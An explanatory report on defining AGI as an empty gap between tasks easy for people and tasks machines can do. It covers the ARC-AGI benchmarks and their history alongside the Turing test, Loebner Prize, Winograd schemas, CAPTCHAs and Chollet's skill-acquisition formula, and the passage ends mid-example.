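# Defining AGI as the closing of the gap between people and computers, and the prizes built on that definition

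## What does it mean to define AGI as a gap between people and computers?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on what a machine would have to do to qualify. Some people hold that AGI has arrived when nobody can find a task that ordinary people can do without special training but computers still fail. This report calls that the gap definition. Its best-known advocate is the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024. The Foundation runs a yearly competition, the ARC Prize, and builds the ARC-AGI series of tests that the competition uses.

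ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of grids, works out the rule that changes one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out how each game works and what counts as winning.

Each of these tests is a benchmark, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and over time. A human baseline is the human result they compare a machine's score with. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the games, sets its baseline at roughly the median number of moves people needed to finish a level the first time they saw it.

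A hidden test set is a group of tasks that the organisers keep secret so that nobody can train a system on the answers. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The Foundation uses half of the hidden games, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the other half fully private for the competition.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. It can greatly affect how well the model performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

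### Three wordings

When ARC Prize (2024) announced the competition in June 2024, it defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, without comparing computers with people. Chollet introduced that comparison in December, after OpenAI's model o3 had scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that AGI will have arrived once it is "simply impossible" to devise a task that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard.

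The zero-gap wording followed on 24 March 2025, when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) defined the gap as the set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and said AGI is reached when that gap is zero, meaning that there are no remaining tasks "we can find" that challenge AI.

ARC Prize's undated page *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." This definition comes from Chollet's 2019 account of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

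The any-skill wording dates from 2026. The technical paper on ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched that March, reserves the term AGI for a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The Foundation repeated this wording exactly in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that September. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from April of the same year, opens with a looser version, that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human.

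Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, used two of these ideas in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, as the preview of ARC-AGI-3 opened in July 2025. He gave learning efficiency as the more technical definition, then added what he called an "observational" one, that AGI is here once we can "no longer come up with problems" that people solve and machines fail. As long as the Foundation, "or humanity in general", can still find such problems, he said, there is no AGI.

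Kamradt and his colleagues use the definition based on learning efficiency and the one based on the gap between people and computers interchangeably. The two are closely related, but learning efficiency concerns how a system gets its skills, while the gap is made up of skills that people have and the system lacks.

### The gap as a difference between two sets

Some notation makes the zero-gap wording easier to examine. Let H be the set of tasks that are easy for people and M the set of tasks the machine can do. The gap is H ∖ M, read "H minus M": everything in H that is not also in M. AGI, on the gap definition, requires

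H ∖ M = ∅

which is to say that the gap is empty and every human-easy task lies within the machine's reach.

Tasks in M but outside H don't affect the gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Proving the hypothesis is far outside H, so the achievement enlarges M without narrowing the gap. Tasks that neither people nor machines can do don't count toward the gap either, and Kamradt (2025), in *Measuring AGI*, assigns them to a separate discussion of superintelligence.

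H includes everything people can do collectively. When Kamradt says that people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, he means that some testers solved each task, though many individual testers failed many of them. So a machine that covers H would do more than most individual people can.

The condition is easier to refute than to prove, which shapes how the Foundation uses it. "Every task in H is in M" is a universal statement, so one exception refutes it. Chollet could therefore deny that o3 was AGI because it still failed a few puzzles, even though he called its score a breakthrough in the same post. No finite number of successes can prove the statement, because people can always add to H by inventing another game.

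A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system can do every task in H. Even if the 55 games in the semi-private set were a random draw from H, a system that fails a share p of all human-easy tasks would pass every game with probability (1 − p)^55, which is still 5% when p is 5.3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 5% significance level, with failure on about one human-easy task in twenty. The games are also nothing like a random draw from H. They are all turn-based, use a 64 by 64 grid and contain no language, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether the system can fold a shirt or understand a joke.

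The Foundation accepts this. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 99.9% on those hidden games under one of two harnesses. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress, pointed to the test's narrow scope, and declined to call the model AGI.

In practice, though, refutation is less clear-cut, because neither M nor H has a precise boundary. M depends on the harness, budget and time a model is given. The game in OpenAI's example was a counterexample to AGI on the official leaderboard, but stopped being one when OpenAI changed the software around the model. For H, someone has to decide how many people must succeed at a task, and how fast, before it counts as easy.

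### "There is no such task" and "we cannot find one"

The March 2025 wording requires that we can no longer find a task that is easy for people and that the machine fails. Whether such a task exists depends only on the abilities of people and the machine, but whether we can find one also depends on the people searching. Let F be the part of the gap that somebody has found. If the gap is empty, F must be empty. But F can also be empty when the gap is not, because the searchers looked in the wrong places, ran out of money, or stopped looking.

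Kamradt's observational version has the advantage that people can apply it. Nobody can inspect the whole of H, so a definition that required proof of an empty gap would never let anyone announce AGI, whereas anyone can see whether searchers are still finding tasks in the gap. But the verdict then depends on how hard people search. Suppose the same machine exists in two worlds. In one, a team of puzzle designers has funding for a year and, in the eighth month, finds a task that people find easy and the machine fails. In the other, funding ends after six months, nobody replaces the team, and people conclude that they can no longer find such tasks. Under the observational version, the second world has AGI and the first does not, although the machines are identical.

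Finding a gap takes considerable effort, and that effort has grown. Chollet made ARC-AGI-1, about a thousand tasks, by himself, Kamradt told Scientific American. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation had more than 400 people check that humans could solve the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, it set up a game studio and wrote its own game engine. It then tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, who played for about 428 hours, and the finished test contains 135 games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI, but the 99.9% score came less than six months later. A designer working alone in 2026 with the resources Chollet had in 2019 might well have found no gap and wrongly concluded that none existed.

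As one gap closes, the Foundation looks for another. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". In its review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) described its method as a loop of studying what the new systems can do, rebuilding the benchmark around what they still cannot do, and repeating until the gap is zero. In the notation above, M grows every few months, and the searchers look for tasks just outside it. Another test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027, according to Faisal.

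The two readings also differ in how they judge a mistaken announcement of AGI. Suppose people announce AGI because they agree that the machine no longer fails any task that is easy for humans, and two years later someone finds a class of such tasks that the same machine fails. The announcement was false from the start if AGI means that no such task exists. If AGI means only that nobody can find one, the announcement was true at the time and later stopped being true, which is odd because the machine didn't change. Chollet's "simply impossible" sounds like the stricter reading, Kamradt's version is plainly the looser one, and the March 2025 sentence contains both.

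### Driving lessons

Kamradt's examples of what people learn outside anything like training data are speaking English, driving a car and riding a bike. Driving shows how far the wordings can diverge. The example here assumes that a learner needs forty hours at the wheel and that driving counts as easy for people, since most adults manage it. It also involves three imaginary machines.

The veteran is a system that drives as well as any licensed adult, after its developers trained it on millions of hours of recorded driving. It can also do every other task that is easy for humans, but it needed a similarly huge amount of training for each one. The newcomer has just been built and cannot drive yet. It would learn in forty hours, and it learns everything else as fast as a person does. The prodigy learns nearly every skill in half the time a person needs, but it never learns to drive, however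 long it practises.

| Machine | Matches people's learning efficiency | Gap is zero | Any skill, as efficiently as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | No | Yes | No |
| Newcomer | Yes | No, until it has had its lessons | Yes |
| Prodigy | Yes, if the average is what counts | No | No |

Brute-force search, which tries possibilities one after another, is an awkward case for the gap definition. On the page that introduced the zero-gap wording, ARC Prize conceded that such a search could eventually solve ARC-AGI given unlimited time and resources, but denied that this would be true intelligence. A zero gap, taken literally, is therefore not quite what ARC Prize is after.

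The Foundation avoids this problem by choosing tasks that consist of learning something new. If nobody has seen a game before, a system that finishes it must have learned during play, and the number of moves it took measures how efficiently it learned. The three wordings mean nearly the same thing for such tasks, which probably explains why the Foundation uses them interchangeably. They differ for driving, because a driver can already have the skill before the test begins.

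If "easy" means that people can do the task without special training, driving arguably does not belong in H, and the prodigy then passes the zero-gap wording. It still fails the any-skill wording from 2026, because people can learn to drive. They can also learn to play the violin or take out an appendix, so the 2026 wording covers many skills that nobody would call easy.

Under definitions based on expert performance, AGI is reached when a system equals or beats skilled people at demanding or economically valuable work, however it acquired the skill. ARC Prize quotes one popular version, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and accepts it as a useful goal. But it rejects the definition as a measure of intelligence because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. The veteran acquired its skill this way, yet under an expert-performance definition it counts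 as AGI from its first paid trip, however many hours it practiced beforehand.

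## Where did tests built on tasks people find easy come from?

Researchers were testing machines on tasks that ordinary people find easy long before ARC Prize defined AGI as a gap of zero between people and computers. The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that researchers now treat as standard, the Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

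Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well AI can imitate particular people, points out that this was only a forecast, though the figure is easy to mistake for a pass mark.

Turing chose conversation because an interrogator can bring almost any subject into it, and because a machine's looks and strength don't matter. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. An interrogator who thinks up such questions does much the same job as ARC Prize's puzzle designers, but works alone and has only a few minutes.

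Under the gap definition, it doesn't matter if a machine is better than people at a task such as arithmetic, but in Turing's game the machine has to hide it. Turing's imaginary machine, asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about 30 seconds and then answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber noted in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that, on this view, passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

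### Moravec's paradox

Many people find sonnets, long sums and chess problems hard. By the 1980s computers could do some work of this kind, but they could not do things that small children do without thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. According to the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, similarly thought that the hardest human skills to reverse engineer are the ones people use without being aware of them.

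Moravec's explanation, as Rickard summarises it in *Moravec's Paradox*, was that abstract reasoning evolved recently, on top of far older sensory and motor skills. Natural selection has had so long to refine sight and balance that people use them without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Reasoning is less refined, so it feels like an effort even when the calculation is small. If that is right, how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it will be to program, and we should expect the gap between people and computers to contain many tasks.

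Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, had already dismissed this idea in 1983. He called it a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate, while abilities that people share with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. His objection has some merit. People rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as keeping a tally, or hard for both, so tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other probably get disproportionate attention.

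ARC Prize's puzzles also fit Moravec's paradox badly. They look like items from an intelligence test, and Moravec listed intelligence tests among the things computers could do easily, yet five years passed before o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. The long evolution of human eyesight doesn't explain that part of the gap between people and computers.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded a prize based on Turing's idea. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), the first program whose answers nobody could distinguish from a person's would earn $100,000 and a gold medal. The most human-like program each year would earn a smaller sum and a bronze medal.

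Shieber was a referee at the first contest, at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each program and each person stuck to a single topic, and the rules forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing. They ranked the programs and people together from least to most human-like, then marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

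Six programs took part, but equipment failures left only two people. Each conversation lasted about seven minutes. On average the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judges took Joseph Weintraub's winning program for a person. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, for a program. She was answering questions on Shakespeare, and at least one of those judges thought no human could know that much about him.

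Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic. Using methods borrowed from ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965, his program reacted to keywords and repeated the judges' sentences back to them with the pronouns swapped. When the result made no sense, judges could put it down to whimsy. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts could not tell them from those of real patients, because they expected paranoid people to give irrelevant answers.

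Entrants also learned to insert random typing errors. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, by the late 1990s the organisers had dropped the limit on topics and were regulating typing speed, so that typing too fast would not reveal a program. The program that won in 1998 posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, a character nobody would expect to know much.

Shieber argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a task just beyond what current technology can do. His model was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight. Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, set it up in 1959, when engineers understood the basic science but nobody was building such aircraft. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 without any new basic discovery.

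Shieber imagined a yearly prize, starting in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner puts big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the next year everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Shieber thought AI was at about the same stage as flight in this story. A yearly contest could not reward the slow research that mattered, because it would not make next year's chatbot any more convincing. He proposed a prize for promising research instead, with experts choosing the winners, as they do for the Nobel prizes.

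Loebner replied that the competition was a tool for measuring the state of the art. That defence is weak, because nearly all the entrants in 1991 were amateurs and AI researchers had mostly stayed away. Minsky, blunter than Shieber, called the competition a "stupid prize" in a 1995 post to an internet discussion group and offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke it. Biever reported in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (2023) that the contests ended in 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

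### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that nobody could pass by fooling a judge. In 2011 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, who organised a contest based on it, chose questions that people can answer easily, without specialised knowledge or training. ARC Prize now uses "easy for humans" in nearly the same sense.

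Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" obviously refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The organisers would pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask the program what the pronoun refers to.

The pairing guards against shortcuts. Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun. It answers "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, and because the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right. Its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing.

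Levesque also tried to rule out shortcuts that use the word changed between the two versions of a sentence. He rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative to "pregnant", because a program only needs to know that pills can't be pregnant. He rejected a pair about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

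These conditions proved hard to check. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that how often two words appear together depends on which collection of text one searches. Good schemas were also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour.

The software company Nuance paid for a contest in 2016, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The first team to score 90% in both rounds would win $25,000, and the three best programs above 65% in the first round would win $1,000, $750 and $500. To check that the questions were easy for people, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz tried 197 of them on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The organisers then selected 120 questions on which people reliably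 agreed.

Schemas were so hard to write that the organisers filled the first round with ambiguous pronouns in passages from old children's novels, according to *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019). These passages had no twin sentences, so they lacked the main protection against shortcuts. Even so, none of the six systems entered reached the second round, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The best score was 58%, by Quan Liu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, according to the encyclopedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge*. Nobody won any money, and the contest ended before any program had faced an actual Winograd schema. Nuance later stopped sponsoring the competition, and Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge, no longer offers the $25,000.

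Programs reached 90% three years after the contest. They used pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words from a very large amount of text before people adapt it to a particular task. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his collaborators reached 72.5% on 273 of the published questions by adapting a pretrained language model to problems of this kind. By November, another team had reached 90.1%.

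Levesque's collaborators Davis and Leora Morgenstern, writing with Kocijan and others, say that solving the schemas is not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They also list the people who had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would motivate "very smart engineering types" to look for clever tricks for one narrow problem, and that nobody would take up the larger problem of understanding language. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the schemas with the right resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he made the first big advance on them.

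Hofstadter was right that the narrow problem would be solved while the larger one remained open. He was less right about the method, since pretraining was not devised as a trick for pronouns and proved useful for nearly every other language task.

### Keeping machines out

While the organisers of these prizes hoped that a program would eventually succeed, website owners had reason to hope that programs would fail, because spammers were using them to imitate human visitors. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) proposed using tasks that people could do and computers couldn't to keep programs out. They called these tests CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". A typical one shows distorted letters, which the visitor has to type out. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, an early article on the idea, describes it as the opposite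 of Turing's goal. The judge is also a computer, which has to set and mark a test that other computers can't pass.

The idea came from cryptography, where codes rely on problems in number theory that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Attempts to break those codes have produced better methods for solving the problems. Von Ahn and colleagues called the CAPTCHA a "win-win situation" because either the puzzle stays unsolved and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody writes a program that solves it and AI has advanced. Spammers would in effect be supporting research on tasks that people could still do better than programs.

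The second half of that argument assumes that whoever breaks the test has solved the underlying problem and will share the method. A spammer can instead pay people to type the letters, or find a flaw in one website's puzzles, and neither advances AI. A spammer who does solve the underlying problem has a strong incentive to keep the method secret. Prize organisers can deal with secrecy by asking winners to share their work. The Winograd rules encouraged any winner to hand over source code, and ARC Prize pays only for open-source systems.

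### Language models pass the Turing test

In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported the first good evidence that a machine could pass the three-party version of the test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The participants, 126 students and 158 paid online volunteers, played just over 1,000 games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention.

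Some of the models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the published version of the study, Jones and Bergen added 396 fifteen-minute games, with OpenAI's newer GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

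| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, too often for simple guessing. They noticed a difference between the machine and the person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen attribute this mistake to interrogators comparing each partner with their own idea of what people are like, which a machine can fit better than a real person does.

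Other experiments have given mixed results. *Who are you?* describes a simpler game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. The players recognised the models 60% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where everyone judged everyone else, and the participants only sometimes mistook models for people.

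Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, because Finnish is scarcer in training data than English and its colloquial form is very different from the written one. They set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 passed: of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language did worst, because they took slang as a sign of a human author. With only 36 games the result is imprecise, and judges in a larger study might be right about two-thirds of the time. But the model wrote its own role instructions, whereas GPT-4.5 had needed researchers to tell it how to seem human.

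Few people announced AGI, largely because of what the interrogators asked about. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a player was a person. Bergen told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". GPT-4o's score supports this, because without a persona it did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that can do almost nothing but chat.

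For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 imitation tests on 37 AI systems, with tasks ranging from conversation to estimating colours. An earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), found that skill at imitation barely correlated with the usual measures of AI performance.

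Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone. A machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, and slang by itself would not achieve that. This is a good defence of the result, but the result is still about imitation. In the same month as their first paper, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people could solve and the leading models mostly could not. Under the gap definition, the models were therefore not AGI, even if interrogators mistook them for people.

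Even people who believe AGI has arrived give the Turing test little weight. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, four academics there argued in *Nature* that current language models already qualify as AGI. They sorted the evidence into three tiers and put the Turing test in the lowest, below expert work such as gold-medal results at olympiads.

### What later designers could learn

Davis and his colleagues published their schemas on the web years before companies began training language models on web text, so it is hard to be sure a model had never seen the answers. Davis wrote another 60 in 2015 and has never published them. ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden for the same reason. Secrecy only protects against memorised answers, and it would not have stopped anyone from training a model on thousands of similar sentences, which is roughly how programs reached 90%.

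Designers can also block only the shortcuts they think of. No rule that ignored the changed word could solve Levesque's pairs, but he could not have known in 2011 what a model could learn from billions of words of text. Shieber had seen something similar at a series of government-funded contests in which programs extracted information from messages. Over the years the entrants used simpler and simpler language processing, because spotting keywords worked better on such a restricted task. One remedy is to vary the task. Chollet gave each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 its own rule so that a trick for one would be little help with the next.

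Paying for imitation also rewards deception, and better questions can't fix that. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts a 1995 argument by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford that the Turing test was a harmful goal for AI, because a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble". They wanted researchers to build systems that extend human abilities instead of copying them. The Loebner Prize paid out every year for the best imitation, and entrants responded with typing errors and invented characters. ARC Prize also compares machines with people, but it scores them on whether they solve the task and, in the 2026 games, on how many moves they take, so giving a program delays, typing errors or an invented character doesn't raise its score.

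## What theory of intelligence stands behind the definition?

ARC-AGI came out of François Chollet's complaint about how AI researchers measured intelligence. In 2019, when he worked at Google, they mostly judged a system by its skill at a particular task, such as a board game or video game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine and proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead.

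### How developers buy skill

His main example is chess. In 1973 Allen Newell expected that a program would need planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because human players use all of these. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of them. Its builders had learned how to make a chess computer, but the machine and their methods were of little use beyond similar board games.

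Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because a strong player must have learned the game using a general ability that would also work for other subjects. Deep Blue's skill came from the thinking its engineers did. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

Developers can therefore "buy" skill by building knowledge into a system or by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen and a good response to each, then handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well. He thought the game-playing systems of the time were similar. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions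 had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet argues that skill at a single task never showed intelligence in a machine, unless the task was itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. This is his response to a complaint made by the writer Pamela McCorduck, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet's argument is reasonable, but it also applies to his own test. *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's 2026 paper, says that leading models have probably trained, deliberately or not, on so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that they hardly need to adapt to new ones.

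### The formula

Chollet's formula relies on algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols s, written K(s) here, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. K(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given t as input. Programs are strings too, so K(s | t) can be used to measure how much of a task's solution a system already contains.

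Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p · D / (P + E) ]

The average is over the scope, the set of tasks on which an evaluator wants to judge the system. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. To measure humanlike intelligence, the evaluator would set ω to zero for tasks unrelated to human life. The sum is over all the courses of training that would bring the system up to θ, and p is the probability of each, so a system that only sometimes learns the task gets a lower score.

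The fraction D / (P + E) measures efficiency. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing French adds almost nothing to a chess program's P. E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the solution's length. A repeated lesson adds to E only if the system hasn't already absorbed it.

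D is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and a point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but fails on a third point, at −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. D measures how much the short program would have to change to work on new cases. If it already works on them, D is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

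Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain new game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. Let D be 0.5 for both, let ω and θ be 1, and assume both always succeed in the end. Each practice game contains 30 bits of relevant information that the learner doesn't yet have.

The quick learner absorbs all 30 bits from each game and plays well after 10 games. It has received 300 bits, so E is 0.3. The slow learner absorbs 5 bits per game and needs 60 games to reach the same skill. Whatever it failed to absorb was still new to it in the next game, so it has received 1,800 bits and E is 1.8. The table adds a third player, whose developers wrote 900 of the 1,000 bits into it before its first game.

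| Player (invented numbers) | P | E | D | D / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pre-programmed player | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three play equally well, but the quick learner scores four times as high as the slow one and about twenty times as high as the pre-programmed player. Built-in knowledge lowers a score by making P larger and by making D smaller, since less of the solution is left to work out.

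### Equal priors and core knowledge

Since the formula includes priors (P), it should be possible to compare systems that start with different knowledge. In practice nobody can measure everything a system knows about a task, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and says that a test should list the priors it assumes. ARC Prize points out that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and machines that haven't trained on large amounts of text.

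People can't set aside the knowledge they were born with, so a fair test has to assume that machines have it too. For a list of that knowledge, Chollet turned to the theory of core knowledge, which the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed by studying infants. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, describe four mental systems that people share from a very early age:

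- Objects hold together, move along continuous paths, and affect one another only by touching.
- Agents, such as people and animals, pursue goals and do so efficiently.
- Quantities can be compared, added and subtracted, at least roughly.
- Places have a geometry of distances, angles and directions.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, since they tend to look longer at something new or surprising. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) describes an experiment in which four-month-olds saw the two ends of a rod sticking out from behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two short pieces. When the ends had moved together, the infants had evidently taken them for a single rod, but when the ends had stayed still, the infants looked equally long at both outcomes.

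Newly hatched chicks also have some of these abilities, which suggests that the abilities don't depend on experience. For number, Kinzler and Spelke cite the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers beyond three. Mundurukú adults who have never had a mathematics lesson can still add large quantities approximately.

Chollet's list became design rules. His puzzles contain no words, no pictures of real objects, and not even arrows, because people have to learn what an arrow means. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also ruled out digits, pictures of keys or flowers, and the use of green to mean "go".

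Chollet acknowledged that the list is not settled. Spelke now counts at least six systems, separating places from geometry and adding one for social beings. *ARC-AGI-3* lists basic physics among its priors, but not number.

Equal priors are also hard to enforce. Adults who take the test have decades of experience, and a language model has trained on a large part of the internet. In 2019 Chollet wrote that "AI systems with more extensive priors" than the test assumes should not take it. Read strictly, that would exclude most of the commercial models that the Foundation now tests. The best defence is that only relevant knowledge matters, and facts about history or chemistry don't help with coloured grids. This defence is weaker for a model that has trained on thousands of similar grids.

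### Solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle

Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, half for training and half for evaluation, and kept the other 200 private. A puzzle has about three worked examples on average, and usually one test grid. Grids can be any size up to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colours. Solvers have to construct the whole answer grid, including choosing its size, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong. They got three attempts under the original rules.

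One of the puzzles Chollet prints involves a red shape and a blue one. The grids below are a smaller, made-up version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares.

```
Example 1, before      Example 1, after
. . . . . . .          . . . . . . .
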